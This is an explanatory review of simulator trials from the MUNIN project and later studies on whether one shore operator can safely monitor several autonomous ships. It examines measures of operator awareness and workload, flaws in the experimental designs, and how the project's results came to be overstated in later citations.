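# Simulator experiments with one shore operator monitoring several autonomous ships

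## Shore control centres and what the experiments measure

A shore control centre is a room on land from which people monitor ships and, when needed, control them. Some companies and researchers call it a remote operation centre. The ships are autonomous in a limited sense. Onboard software steers them along a planned route and keeps them clear of other traffic, while an operator ashore watches and steps in when the software cannot handle a situation. Plans for these ships usually have one operator monitor several at once. Since 2014, a small number of research groups have used ship simulators to study whether one person can do this safely.

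Much of the thinking about shore control centres goes back to MUNIN (Maritime Unmanned Navigation through Intelligence in Networks), a research project that the European Union co-funded from 2012 to 2015. Its partners studied a dry bulk carrier on long ocean voyages, with a crew aboard for departure and arrival and nobody aboard for the deep-sea leg between. The project team included a shore control centre in the concept before the work began. MUNIN's *Final Report Summary* explains that a ship without people ashore would need extremely complex software to handle every eventuality, whereas simpler software can deal with most situations if a human ashore handles the rare, difficult ones.

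### The operator's task

*Control centre for unmanned ships* (Rødseth, 2014), a set of slides from inside the project, divides the work between ship and shore according to how well the voyage is going. Most of the time the ship follows its voyage plan and sends periodic status updates, and the operator only monitors. When a known kind of event occurs, the onboard system adapts the plan itself and, if required, waits for the operator to acknowledge the decision. In special situations the operator overrides the system and steers the ship from shore. If communication fails completely, the ship enters a fail-to-safe mode and operates safely for as long as it can while the people ashore begin planning its recovery.

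The operator's desk in the prototype centre has six screens. *Final Report Shore Control Centre* (MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf, 2015) describes a dashboard for each ship, with 145 items of information sorted into nine panels. Each panel has a coloured flag. Green means that all values are within their limits, yellow means that something needs the operator's attention but perhaps no action, and red means a critical situation that the operator must investigate at once. The operator checks the fleet by cycling through the dashboards one ship at a time. A supervisor can shift work between desks and call in a captain and an engineer for serious trouble. For precise manoeuvring, the captain and the operator move to a separate situation room with its own steering controls.

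An operator can gain control of a ship in two ways, and the difference matters in nearly every experiment. In a handover, the automation detects a problem and passes control to the operator. In a takeover, the operator detects a problem that the automation has not reported and takes control. Takeovers are harder. In *Remote Monitoring and Control of Unmanned Vessels*, Porathe (2014) points out that a person watching several ships has to rely on automatic alerts, and that people who expect a machine to look for deviations tend to stop looking themselves. Psychologists call this automation bias. It can lead to omission errors, in which the operator fails to act because the automation gave no warning.

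### Why the ship count matters, and where six came from

The ship count is the number of ships assigned to one operator at once, and it largely determines how many people a centre needs. Rødseth's slides list one operator per 6 ships and, for every 30 ships, one supervisor, one relief operator, one engineer and one captain. That makes nine people on duty for 30 ships. With the other posts unchanged, the same fleet would need 14 people at three ships per operator and 34 at one ship per operator. Each post has to be staffed day and night, so the centre must employ several times as many people as are on duty. In its base scenario, MUNIN's financial analysis estimated that an unmanned bulk carrier would bring a gain of 7 million US dollars in expected present value over 25 years. That gain included savings on personnel and the effects of changes in ship design. Another motive is a shortage of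 seafarers, which is one reason for a Norwegian trial in which one person ashore manages engineering systems on three vessels, according to Gulf Oil and Gas' *Kongsberg takes another step towards autonomous vessel operation*.

A high ship count may be unsafe because it can overload the operator. MacKinnon, Man and colleagues warn in *Command and Control of Unmanned Vessels* that an overloaded operator may be unable to diagnose a sudden failure in a complex and opaque system and recover from it in time. But a low ship count can be dangerous too. The shipping magazine Hansa (2021) carried the argument that boredom will probably be the greater risk once the technology is mature, since the operator would spend week after week watching ships on which nothing goes wrong. If both concerns are right, operators may do best at some middle number of ships, which could only be found by comparing several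 ship counts.

MUNIN listed six ships per operator as an assumption and did not derive it from such a comparison. Rødseth's slides, presented on 6 March 2014, give one centre per 100 ships, one operator per 6 and one supervisor per 30 under the heading "Assumptions", with no calculation behind any of these ratios. Two months later Porathe, who worked on the same project, wrote more cautiously that the team assumed one operator could monitor more than one vessel but had still to determine how many. By the first simulator trial, in September 2014, six was the project's main hypothesis and the workstation had six dashboards. The trials could therefore show at most whether people coped with six ships at that desk, not whether they would have done better with three. MacKinnon and colleagues recorded the result as inconclusive on the harder claim that one operator can manage six ships when two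 events coincide.

The figure is often cited with a working routine that has even less evidence behind it. Arholm (2019), *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, describes the routine in a master's thesis on an experiment at the Dutch maritime research institute MARIN. The operator would spend five minutes actively monitoring each ship, then 30 minutes passively monitoring all of them. Arholm credits this to Man, Weber and colleagues (2018), *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, and complains that MUNIN never explained how the routine was devised or tested. The experiment in the 2018 article is very unlikely to have tested it. With six ships, one round takes an hour (six five-minute inspections plus the 30 minutes of passive monitoring), but the simulator runs lasted only about 20 to 30 minutes each. Man's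 doctoral thesis (2019), *Towards a Pluralistic Epistemology*, also summarises the experiment's procedure and mentions no timetable for inspections.

So the routine is best treated as a second-hand report of a plan. If the operator followed it for six ships, always in the same order, each ship would go 55 minutes between close inspections. At 12 knots, it would cover 11 nautical miles in that time. Meanwhile, its safety would depend on the flags and on whatever the operator noticed in the general view.

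### What the experiments measure

Most of the experiments try to measure situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley defines as perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. For example, an operator might see a new symbol on the electronic chart, understand that it is a fishing boat crossing the route from starboard, and foresee that the two vessels will meet unless the operator's own ship gives way. No instrument can measure situation awareness directly, so researchers infer it from what operators do and what they report about themselves.

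The simplest measure is detection, meaning whether the operator noticed the problem. *From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015) used video from one of MUNIN's trials to find that an operator had missed an alarm because handling several tasks at once had narrowed his attention. Counting detections captures such a failure well, but it doesn't measure whether operators who noticed a problem also understood it, or noticed it early enough to act. It can also overstate how well operators would perform at work, since volunteers in a simulator know that something is likely to go wrong and may watch more closely than a person in the fifth hour of an ordinary shift.

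Response time is the interval between the start of a problem and the operator's reaction. If a rudder jams and the operator switches the ship to manual control 40 seconds later, the response time is 40 seconds. The figure depends heavily on which events the researcher counts as the start and the reaction, since an operator may click on the right ship long before making a sensible decision. A quick response can also be wrong. Operators who never respond have no response time, and if the researcher leaves them out of the average, a group with many misses can look fast.

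There is also no agreement on how quickly the operator should be able to take over. Hansa reports that engineers want this to happen within seconds, while human factors specialists think in terms of the minutes a person needs to understand the situation. MUNIN's hypotheses included a sudden evasive manoeuvre with the other ship 4 nautical miles away. At that distance, two ships meeting head-on at 12 knots each are ten minutes from collision, and the operator has to spend part of that time finding out which ship is in trouble and why.

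The closest point of approach is the smallest distance between two ships as they pass. It measures the outcome of the operator's action, and one can calculate it in advance if both ships hold course and speed. If r is the other ship's position relative to one's own and v is its relative velocity, the ships are closest at time t = −(r·v)/|v|², when the distance between them is |r + vt|.

If a ship is heading north at 12 knots, and another ship 4 nautical miles east and 4 north of it is heading west at the same speed, they will collide after 20 minutes unless one of them changes course or speed. If the operator immediately slows the first ship to 9 knots, the other passes ahead of it at a closest distance of 0.8 nautical miles. If the operator waits ten minutes before slowing it, that distance falls to 0.4. Real ships take time to lose speed, so the true margins would be smaller. In this example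 the delay halves the safety margin, which is why researchers like to report response time and closest point of approach together.

The closest point of approach also has limits as a measure. A large passing distance may result from luck, or from an exaggerated turn that brings the ship close to a third vessel. It also depends on how the ships are positioned at the start. In Arholm's experiment, participants could change their routes freely, so the other ship did not always start from the same distance, and he had to correct for this in the statistics. The measure has no meaning when the scenario is an engine failure with no other ships nearby.

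The remaining two measures are questionnaires. SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, asks operators to rate their own awareness. After a run with alarms on two ships, an operator might rate how familiar the situation felt and how much concentration it took. Operators can't report missing something they didn't know was there, so one who never noticed a drifting boat may still give a high rating. Arholm found no significant relation between participants' ratings of their awareness and the distance at which their ships passed the other vessel. He left out SART's workload items to avoid measuring workload twice. Stopping the simulation to question operators about the traffic would test their knowledge against fact, but Arholm decided against it because the questions might make them more alert.

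With NASA's Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), operators rate their workload on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. An operator who had to answer radio calls while a red flag was showing would probably rate time pressure high. Researchers usually collect the ratings once, after a run, so a single score may cover 28 dull minutes and two frantic ones. A low score may mean that the task was comfortable, or that the operator had too little to do and had stopped paying attention.

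### Comparing one ship count with another

The simplest way to compare ship counts is to test different people at each one. Arholm did this with 13 participants, of whom four watched one ship, four watched three and five watched six. Nobody carries over practice or tiredness from another ship count, but differences between people get mixed up with the effect of the number of ships. His participants were aged 21 to 72 and ranged from students to working mariners. He assigned them at random within each occupation, which helps, but in groups of four or five, one unusually good or bad operator can still shift the average a lot.

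A researcher can instead have the same people work at several ship counts and compare each person's results across them. This needs fewer participants, but people learn as they go. Someone who monitors three ships after one has had extra practice by then, so the researcher has to vary the order. Experiments that use this repeated design don't always vary the number of ships. The six participants Man describes each went through four scenarios in random order, but every scenario had six ships, so the experiment can compare the scenarios with each other but can't show the effect of ship count.

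A factorial design varies several factors at once in planned combinations. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng used five factors with two settings each, including one ship or three and a critical time window of 20 or 60 seconds, which gives 32 possible combinations. If the design is balanced, half of the participants have one ship and half have three, and the other four factors occur equally often in each half, so their effects cancel out when one compares the halves. All 32 participants then contribute to the estimate for every factor. Testing how factors combine, such as whether three ships do harm only when time is short, requires comparing smaller groups of about eight.

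This planning is meant to avoid confounding, in which two things change together and their effects can't be separated. In this field, the most likely confusion is between ship count and event load, the number of problems that need the operator's attention in a given time. For example, one operator might have six ships, all on course with green flags, while another has a single ship with an engine alarm and a fishing boat in its path. The first operator has almost nothing to do, while the second has to decide which problem to deal with first. If the second operator performs worse, that doesn't show that monitoring more ships improves performance, because the event load also differed.

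At sea, an operator who monitors more ships is usually also more likely to face simultaneous problems. Suppose, for illustration, that each ship needs help at random moments, once every 12 hours on average, and that each problem takes 20 minutes to solve. An operator with six ships then gets a call every two hours on average, and the chance that another ship will need help while the operator is dealing with the first is about 13 per cent. With three ships, the chance is about 5 per cent. Both chances would be lower if the ships were more reliable, and much higher in a storm that hit the whole fleet.

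In a simulator, the researcher can vary ship count and event load separately. MUNIN's last test kept the ship count at six and varied whether the alarms came from one ship or two, so it tested event load. The opposite experiment gives every operator the same single incident and changes only the number of quiet ships around it. This isolates the effect of ship count, because the operator has to find the right ship among several and build up a picture of one they may not have looked at closely for some time. If an experiment adds an incident with every ship, a drop in performance could come from either change.

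## The MUNIN trials in Warnemünde, 2014 and 2015

MUNIN's first two trials used six ships and gave the operator a problem on only one ship at a time. They were held at the Maritime Simulation Centre in Warnemünde, Germany, on 2 and 3 September 2014 and from 18 to 20 February 2015. According to *Final Report* (MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf, 2015), the aim was to find out whether the prototype desk let one person manage a single event on a single ship. This was a much more modest aim than testing the project's main hypothesis of six ships per operator.

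### The desk and its 54 flags

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg asked six nautical officers who taught there what a person ashore would need to know, in order to decide what each ship's dashboard should contain. Their answers supplied the 145 items. In *Human Factors in Remote Monitoring and Control of Unmanned Vessels*, Porathe (2014) sorts these into nine groups: voyage, sailing, observations, safety and emergencies, security, cargo and stability, technical systems, the shore control centre itself, and administration. The sailing group includes heading, speed, rudder angle and the ship's predicted position three, six and nine minutes ahead. The observations group includes the radar picture, a list of nearby ships with their closest points of approach, video, sound from an outdoor microphone and the ship's motions.

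Each ship has one flag for each group, so an operator with six ships has 54 flags to watch. A flag normally turns yellow or red when a value crosses a preset limit and the onboard software can't correct it, so the operator isn't alerted to deviations that the ship can handle alone. A set of circles beside each dashboard shows whether the ship's own software, people ashore, people on board, or the fail-to-safe mode is in control.

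Most of the other screens show one ship at a time. In Porathe's drawing of the planned desk, the operator has selected ship 5, and the sea chart, the voyage overview and the conning display (which shows heading, speed and rudder) all switch to that ship. An operator looking closely at one ship therefore has only the coloured flags for monitoring the other five, which is one way a higher ship count could do harm.

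### Who took part

The published study of the trials, a 2015 article by Man and colleagues, had five participants: four male master mariners and one female ship engineer. They were 28 to 49 years old and had spent between 3 and 18 years at sea. The article does not date the trials, but it describes two days of scenarios, which fits the September session and not the three-day session in February. MacKinnon and colleagues do not give the number of participants for either session, so readers cannot tell from their report how many people the February results are based on.

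The five took turns in the different jobs. In each scenario, one of the mariners sat at the operator's desk and another played the captain in charge of the centre. The engineer took part in the two engine-fault scenarios. A member of the project team played the supervisor, partly to keep the scenarios from straying too far from their purpose. Because each scenario had a single operator, the article's account of "the operator" in the collision scenario describes one man on one occasion.

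Each participant had about two hours of preparation, including roughly one hour of individual instruction and practice on the system. The researchers filmed the scenarios, asked participants to think aloud and interviewed them after each one. They then searched the transcripts for recurring problems. This is a sensible way to find out why a design causes trouble, but the article reports no response times or workload scores, so readers can't tell from it how large any of the problems was.

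### The scenarios

The accounts differ on the number of scenarios. After the first session, MUNIN announced that the partners had run eight, using three connected ship-handling simulators to test all the prototypes and not only the desk. Man and colleagues describe five, and MacKinnon and colleagues describe six for the two sessions together. These last two lists overlap and together contain seven different situations.

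| Situation | What the operator saw first | What the people ashore had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Another ship follows the collision rules and the unmanned ship must give way | Flags and the software's own evasive manoeuvre | Watch the manoeuvre until the situation is over |
| Another ship breaks the collision rules | Red flag | Assess the danger and take remote control if appropriate |
| Injection pump failure | Yellow flag | Diagnose the fault, plan maintenance and decide what to do |
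| Water overflow in the engine | Yellow flag | Much the same as for the pump |
| Heavy weather | Yellow flag, then red | Respond after the weather routing software has failed |
| Precise manoeuvring | No fault: a planned operation | Arrange to meet the boarding team and steer through a channel |
| Crew change | No fault: a planned operation | Confirm that the pilot on board is ready to take full control |

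A flag was meant to signal every fault or danger, so the trials tested handovers. No takeovers were planned, although the unfinished software sometimes failed to raise an alarm.

### One scenario from flag to action

In the second situation in the table, the operator has to take several steps between seeing a flag and changing course. Another ship is approaching and does not follow the collision rules, and a red flag appears on the unmanned ship's dashboard. The operator silences the alarm, opens the panel under the flag and works down through its layers to find the cause. He then checks the sea chart for the other ship's position and the conning display for what his own ship is doing.

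If the operator wants help, he tells the supervisor, who calls the captain. The captain has seen nothing of the situation, so the operator has to brief him. The captain then makes the decision. The two of them can change the ship's course and speed from the operator's desk, or go to the situation room and steer with a joystick on a projected chart.

In the trial the operator first tried to resolve the danger himself. "I called the captain late", he admitted afterwards. He was a trained navigator and thought he could manage, and the centre had no rule on when an operator must ask for help. When the engine failed, the mariner at the desk soon realised that he lacked the technical knowledge and asked for the engineer. Operators seem to have waited longest to ask for help with the problems they knew most about, which is a problem for a centre that plans to recruit experienced navigators as operators.

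Man and colleagues put much of the blame on the organisation. The captain had the final say but was the last to learn what was going on, and they call him the weakest link in the team. More training at the desk would not fix this. The centre could let the operator decide alone in urgent cases or bring in the captain at the first yellow flag, but the second option would take up a lot of the captain's time if 30 ships shared one captain, as MUNIN assumed.

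### Other difficulties at the desk

One operator missed an alarm while handling several tasks, and others nearly missed one on the screen. A participant said, "If there is no audio with the alarm, we probably would miss it". These lapses matter because operators became distracted even though only one ship at a time had a problem.

The participants found it hard to verify an alarm once they had noticed it. An officer on a bridge feels the ship roll and hears the engine, which helps them judge whether a reading on a screen makes sense. Operators ashore lack these cues, and one participant asked for cameras and sound from the ship. The officers who drew up the 145 items had asked for both, so the prototype apparently did not yet deliver everything on their list.

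The flags also gave operators a poor sense of urgency, because a red flag looked the same whether they had two minutes to act or twenty. Some operators said they could feel that a situation was heading for red. Others were taken by surprise, and the researchers had set some alarm limits so badly that the alarms came late. One participant said the system created panic.

Man and colleagues conclude that a shore control centre should not copy a ship's bridge. They think alarms should come earlier ashore than on board, because the person ashore needs extra time to understand the situation, and that alarms should also show which way things are moving. This seems right for the faults they observed, but earlier alarms are also more likely to be false, and an operator monitoring six ships has to deal with the false alarms from all of them. The trials can't show how early alarms should come to give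 the operator enough time without too many false alarms.

The researchers acknowledge that some software modules were still under development, the training was short, and there were few participants and scenarios. Unfinished software and short training would tend to make the desk perform worse than a mature system, so a late alarm in these trials does not necessarily show that one operator can't monitor several ships.

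### What "not declined" means

MUNIN divided its main hypothesis into five sub-hypotheses. One was about two events at the same time, and the project tested it later, at Chalmers. The other four fit the Warnemünde scenarios, and MacKinnon and colleagues give all four the verdict "not declined":

- Operators can manage the departure of the onboard team and set the ship to autonomous operation under normal conditions.
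- One operator has enough time to get into the loop for sudden direct control and evasive manoeuvres, for example with the other ship 4 nautical miles away.
- Operators have the awareness and the time they need to solve an engine malfunction and change the voyage plan.
- Operators can bring a team on board and prepare the ship for manual control under normal conditions.

To "get into the loop" means to come to understand a situation well enough to act on it. The report doesn't define "not declined", but the phrase resembles "not rejected" in statistics, which would mean that the researchers found nothing in the trials that made them give up the claim. That is weaker than "confirmed", because a trial can miss evidence against a claim simply by being too small.

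The choice of hypothesis makes the difference larger. In an ordinary statistical test, the default hypothesis is usually the unexciting one, for instance that a new design has no effect, and researchers need strong data to reject it. MUNIN instead used the claim it hoped was true as the default. With few trials, a failure has little chance of showing up, so a small study favours that claim.

A handful of scenarios can't establish that anything is safe. Suppose an operator would fail in one emergency out of four, a rate no shipping company could accept. The chance that five independent trials all go well is still 0.75⁵, or about 24 per cent. If n trials pass without a failure, the highest failure rate p compatible with this result at the 95 per cent confidence level satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For five trials, p is 45 per cent. Bringing it down to 5 per cent would take 59 trials without a failure.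 These figures are an illustration, since MUNIN did not count successes and failures in this way.

Another weakness is that the claims refer to "adequate" situation awareness and "enough" time, but MacKinnon and colleagues set no number that would count as inadequate or too little. They could easily have set one for the claim about the 4-mile distance. According to MUNIN's results brochure, *Research in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, the planned bulk carrier had a service speed of 16 knots. At that distance, it would meet a ship approaching head-on at the same speed in seven and a half minutes. A useful test would have timed how long the operator took to read the flag, find the other ship and brief a captain, and compared the total with the time available. The final report contains no such times.

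The interviews also cast some doubt on the verdict. One participant complained that "The alarm didn't give us a proper time to react", and the operator in the collision scenario called for help late. The researchers may have regarded the late alarms as a fault they could correct, or the February session may have gone better, but the report doesn't separate the results of the two sessions.

MacKinnon and colleagues nevertheless remain confident that the desk allowed safe monitoring of six ships. At one point they write that the hypotheses "confirm" this, but their own verdicts on those hypotheses don't support so strong a claim. They rate the technology more cautiously, placing the desk at technology readiness level 3, which is an experimental proof of concept on the European Union's nine-level scale.

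### The failed test of remote manoeuvring

One claim failed. It concerned the Remote Manoeuvring Support System, which the operator and captain used in the situation room. This software runs a fast simulation of the ship to predict where it will go after a given rudder or engine command. An illustration in the brochure shows a stopping distance of 2.4 nautical miles and turning circles of 0.8 nautical miles to port and 0.9 to starboard. Such predictions matter more ashore than on a bridge, because a person steering from shore can't feel the ship begin to respond.

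The hypothesis was that the operator could foresee the ship's track and manoeuvre safely, efficiently and exactly despite a two-second satellite delay, and that advance plans would help with complicated manoeuvres in unfamiliar waters. Participants planned a river approach, handled the ship in confined waters and dropped anchor so that a crew could board. MacKinnon and colleagues rejected the hypothesis. They attribute the result to the operators' lack of familiarity with how the ship handled and to the support system's limited functions. They suggest a three-dimensional simulation to give operators more of a feeling of being on board.

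The first reason is plausible after so little practice, but the delay may also have contributed. The simulated ship took about two seconds to respond because the prototypes updated slowly. The researchers left a proper study of delay until after the project. Since they never varied the delay, they could not separate its effect from that of the lack of practice. A second group without the delay would have removed this confounding.

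In a centre with six ships per operator, while the operator and captain are in the situation room manoeuvring one ship precisely, somebody else has to watch the other five. Porathe's staffing plan includes one relief operator for every five operators, and this person could presumably step in. The relief operator would then take on five unfamiliar ships at short notice, and neither the article nor the final report describes a trial of such a handover.

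### The missing one-ship baseline

The Warnemünde trials can't show what difference the number of ships made, because it was always six. Each event concerned one ship, and the accounts do not describe what the other five were doing. If an operator needed four minutes to understand a red flag, for example, there would be no way to tell whether monitoring the other five ships had slowed him down.

Most of the difficulties that Man and colleagues describe would probably arise even with a single ship. The lack of feeling for the ship's motion, the badly set alarm limits and the late call to the captain come from the distance to the ship, the prototype or the organisation. The most likely exception is the case of the operator who lost sight of an alarm while multitasking, but they do not say that the other ships distracted him.

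Porathe had warned of problems specific to monitoring many ships. Several ships might need the operator's attention at once, and operators might make "carry over" errors between two ships. For instance, an operator who has just slowed a light, empty ship might expect a fully loaded one to lose speed as quickly. Carry-over errors have little chance to occur in scenarios that involve one ship at a time.

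The project originally intended to compare monitoring one ship with monitoring six. In a presentation dated 25 April 2014, Porathe listed "Situation awareness (1 vessel/6 vessels)" as the first item the team would evaluate, followed by workload, the time needed to get into the loop and the operator's sense of control. The first trial, four months later, used six ships. The final report contains no results for one ship and no explanation of what became of the plan.

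The project's other reports are unlikely to fill the gap. MUNIN's summary for the European Commission lists five reports on remote operation. One is the final report on the shore control centre. The others, judging by their titles, are about design: the centre's technical layout (2013), organisation (2014) and screens (2014), and the manoeuvring software (2014). A more likely source is a separate report on the first round of simulations, which Krüger and Baldauf of Wismar University wrote in 2015. MacKinnon and colleagues list it in their references but take no comparison of ship counts from it, though they would have had good reason to use one, since it bore directly on their main hypothesis.

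## The Chalmers test with alarms on two ships at once, May 2015

The two Warnemünde sessions did not test one of MUNIN's five sub-hypotheses, which was that one operator can monitor six ships adequately even when two events happen at the same time. The project therefore added a third session to its original plan and held it at Chalmers University of Technology from 19 to 21 May 2015.

Events would routinely coincide in a working centre. With one call per ship every 12 hours and 20 minutes per call, as in the earlier illustration, an operator with six ships would get a second call while still handling the first about three times every two days.

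An operator who copes well with single events could still fail when two alarms come at once, because one ship has to wait. Suppose two of the operator's ships each meet another ship head-on at a distance of 4 nautical miles, with every ship doing 16 knots. Both pairs will collide in seven and a half minutes. If the operator needs four minutes to understand and resolve each situation, the first ship is safe, but the operator finishes with the second after eight minutes, half a minute too late. If the second alarm had been an engine fault that could wait an hour, the operator could have dealt with both, but only by handling the collision risk first. The desk at Warnemünde gave little help with that choice, because a red flag looked the same however much time was left.

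### Six scenarios in a grid

MacKinnon and colleagues call the session a pressure test. Its six scenarios use different combinations of alarms, flag colours and number of ships.

| | Several yellow flags | Several red flags | Several of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms on one ship | Scenario 1 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 5 |
| Alarms on two ships | Scenario 2 | Scenario 4 | Scenario 6 |

The events included "ghost" alarms, deviation alarms and alarms for unidentified objects. These names appear to mean false alarms, ships departing from their plans and objects that a ship's sensors detected but could not classify. To distract the participants, the researchers added administrative work such as radio calls from shore. The participants had to decide what to deal with first to keep the ships safe.

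The grid is a small factorial design. If y₁ to y₆ are a participant's average response times in the six scenarios, the effect of having alarms on a second ship is (y₂ + y₄ + y₆)/3 − (y₁ + y₃ + y₅)/3. Yellow and red flags occur equally often in both averages, so the effect of colour cancels out. A researcher could also test whether alarms on a second ship slow responses more when the alarms are critical, by comparing y₄ − y₃ with y₂ − y₁.

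One weakness is that the grid lists only "multiple" flags, without a number. If each ship in trouble showed three flags, the operator would have three alarms in scenario 3 and six in scenario 4. A slower response in scenario 4 could then come from the extra alarms rather than from dividing attention between two ships. Giving both scenarios six alarms would remove this confound. The effect of the radio calls is also hard to isolate, because MacKinnon and colleagues describe them as part of the test in general and mention no matching runs without them.

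One or two ships were in trouble, depending on the scenario. The total was meant to stay at six, so the other four or five would have been quiet.

### What the participants reported

After the scenarios, the participants filled in SART, the questionnaire on situation awareness. In the version that MUNIN used, which R. M. Taylor developed for aircrew, people rate ten aspects of a situation on a scale from 1 to 7. The usual scoring sorts these into three groups:

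- Demand on attention (D): how unstable, complex and variable the situation was.
- Supply of attention (S): how alert the person was, how much they concentrated, how they divided their attention and how much mental capacity they had to spare.
- Understanding (U): how much information they had, how good it was and how familiar the situation felt.

The awareness score is U − (D − S), where U is understanding, D is demand and S is supply.

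Concentration received the highest rating at Chalmers and variability the lowest, while familiarity scored relatively high. MacKinnon and colleagues conclude that the participants generally solved the parallel tasks well, and that handling parallel events demanded more attention even though the participants did not think there were too many disturbing factors. They discuss the ratings as a single set and don't compare the scenarios with alarms on one ship with those on two, so the baseline for "more attention" is unclear.

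The high rating for concentration is hard to interpret. The researchers took it as a sign of demand, but the usual scoring counts concentration as supply, so it raises the awareness score. Suppose two operators give identical ratings, except that one rates his concentration 6 and the other 3. The first scores three points higher for awareness, even if he concentrated so hard on one ship that he missed an alarm on another.

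The low rating for variability is similarly ambiguous. It may mean that little was changing and the situation was manageable, or that the participants missed some of the changes. A record of which alarms they detected could have settled this.

In interviews after the test, the participants described how they had set priorities, using their experience as navigators to simplify the situation enough to manage it. MacKinnon and colleagues call their strategies reasonable but do not describe any of them. The details would have been useful because some strategies are much safer than others. An operator who always takes red flags before yellow ones still has to choose when two ships show red. Finishing with the first ship before opening the second may leave a collision alarm unanswered while the operator deals with a false alarm. An operator who first takes a quick look at both ships avoids that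 mistake but loses some time on each.

### The missing response times and workload scores

The researchers planned to use time histories and workload measurements as well as the questionnaire. A time history could record when each alarm appeared, when the operator opened the panel under the flag and when he acted. These times would show how long the second ship had to wait, which is what the sub-hypothesis is about. Workload scores could show whether alarms on two ships felt much harder to handle than alarms on one.

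The final report gives neither, and it also omits the number of participants who provided the ratings.

A likely reason is lack of time. The report was due on 31 March 2015, seven weeks before the test. According to its revision history, Man added the material on the pressure test on 31 August, the last day of the project, and the team submitted the report two weeks later.

### The 2018 article on six master mariners

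Man and colleagues give a fuller account of how operators handle several alarms in a 2018 article on an experiment that was also part of MUNIN. Six men took part. In his thesis, Man describes the people who sat at the MUNIN desks as experienced master mariners who had never worked as operators ashore.

Each man was responsible for six simulated cargo ships. The workstation was almost the same in concept as the one at Warnemünde, but the researchers had put its screens together differently and built it on a complete ship's bridge system. Comparing the two experiments is therefore risky, because if operators did worse here, the cause could be the more demanding alarms or the different workstation.

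The operator's main task was to avoid collisions. He had to locate and identify other traffic using radar and the Automatic Identification System, through which ships broadcast their identity and position, and he could take remote control of a ship to avoid a collision. As secondary tasks, he had to work out quickly whether an alarm was false and, if necessary, suggest maintenance or a change in navigation.

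A researcher, not software, triggered the collision alarms by lighting up the right panel by hand at a planned moment. This is called the Wizard of Oz technique because a hidden person does the machine's work. It lets every participant face the same alarm at the same point in a scenario, so the timing can't explain differences between them. But it can't show whether real software would have detected the danger in time. Like the Warnemünde trials, this experiment tested handovers, not takeovers.

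Man and colleagues measured performance and asked participants to rate their own situation awareness. They report slow decisions, limits on what the operators could perceive, automation bias and the loss of the feel for a ship's movements that an officer has on board. They also point to a lack of regulation. They conclude that a centre built from reliable components can still serve its operators badly, because the designers paid too little attention to how work ashore differs from work on a bridge.

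Man writes that participants in this experiment and at Warnemünde could fail to notice a new alarm because they were absorbed in an existing one. Psychologists call this attentional tunnelling. An operator diagnosing a fault looks for whatever helps with the diagnosis, so a flag on another ship has to be conspicuous enough to interrupt him. Operators at these desks received only visual information, and Man suggests that the lack of sound may partly explain why they missed alarms, as one participant at Warnemünde had suspected.

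If he is right, designers could prevent some of these misses cheaply by adding a sound, without reducing the number of ships. A sound can alert the operator to a new event, but he must still decide whether to leave a half-diagnosed problem on one ship to look at another. And if all six ships use the same sound, he may learn to ignore it after false alarms.

When an unidentified object appeared at sea, participants got confused and took different actions. Man attributes this partly to the lack of rules for unmanned ships. The responses could all have been defensible, since a navigator may reasonably slow down or turn away from an object he can't identify. But a centre is hard to supervise when its operators react unpredictably, and a colleague who takes over a ship during an incident can't assume he knows what the first operator intended.

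Man also mentions that operators at Warnemünde who switched often between ships could believe they were monitoring one ship while looking at another. This mistake can't happen with a single ship, and it seems more likely when several dashboards have the same layout. An operator who makes it during two simultaneous incidents might send a command meant for one ship to the other.

None of these lapses led to a collision, but Man does not find this reassuring and compares safety in the trials to rolling dice. The small sample supports his caution, since six men with four scenarios each make only 24 runs. Even if the runs were independent, 24 without a collision would be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true collision rate of up to about 12 per cent per run. The evidence is weaker than that because each man contributed four runs. Man's summary also gives no count of missed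 alarms, so it shows that tunnelling occurred but not how often.

The experiment also cannot separate the effects of the desk from those of inexperience. Man notes that the participants were used to protecting their own ship and had reason to feel stressed when they suddenly had six. Experienced operators might miss fewer alarms, but he thinks unfamiliarity explains only part of the problem and also blames how the desk presented information.

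### Whether the two accounts describe the same session

The 2018 article probably uses data from the May 2015 test, but the published descriptions don't confirm this. Both experiments were part of MUNIN, lasted three days, had six ships per operator, used a questionnaire based on SART, and involved false alarms and unidentified objects. MacKinnon and colleagues list only three sessions for the project, and the scenarios in the two at Warnemünde concerned one ship at a time.

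The final report lists six scenarios and Man only four, which is the main discrepancy between them. The secondary tasks also seem to differ, since the final report mentions radio calls and Man mentions diagnosing alarms.

The researchers may have planned six scenarios and run or analysed only four, which would explain the difference, but this is a guess. Each run took 20 to 30 minutes and was followed by a 30-minute interview, so six scenarios would take five to six hours per person before any training. Man gives about five hours per participant, including training, which is enough for four scenarios but not six. If the researchers did drop two scenarios, the grid was no longer balanced, unless they removed a whole column.

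The two accounts give very different impressions of what may be the same session. MacKinnon and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the participants performed well and found the situation fairly familiar. Three years later, Man and colleagues emphasised slow decisions and automation bias. MacKinnon and Man co-wrote both publications. Man's thesis also reports missed alarms and describes the situation as unfamiliar. The accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because six people can do well in most runs and still miss an important alarm in a few, but those few runs matter more than the average when judging whether a centre is safe.

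### From "inconclusive" to "accepted"

The final report's table of results lists the sub-hypothesis on two simultaneous events as "Inconclusive due to limited data analysis (provisionally not declined)" and the other four simply as "not declined". MacKinnon and colleagues acknowledge that more complex events might overload an operator. They call for further tests of strain, bottlenecks, biases and cognitive tunnelling, the problem Man later described.

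The executive summary sounds more confident. It says the tests of the centre were "mostly successful" and show that the main hypothesis, six ships per operator, "cannot be declined". It adds that a real system would need more research but does not mention the inconclusive verdict. This omission matters because the evidence for the main hypothesis can't be stronger than the evidence that operators can handle two events at once.

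Kari, Gausdal and Steinert (2022) cite the final report when introducing their own workload experiment in *EEG Based Workload and Stress Assessment During Remote Ship Operations*. They write that MUNIN's results indicate that the hypothesis "should be accepted", apart from the partly unsuccessful tests of remote manoeuvring. This claim is stronger than "not declined" and leaves out the inconclusive verdict on simultaneous events.

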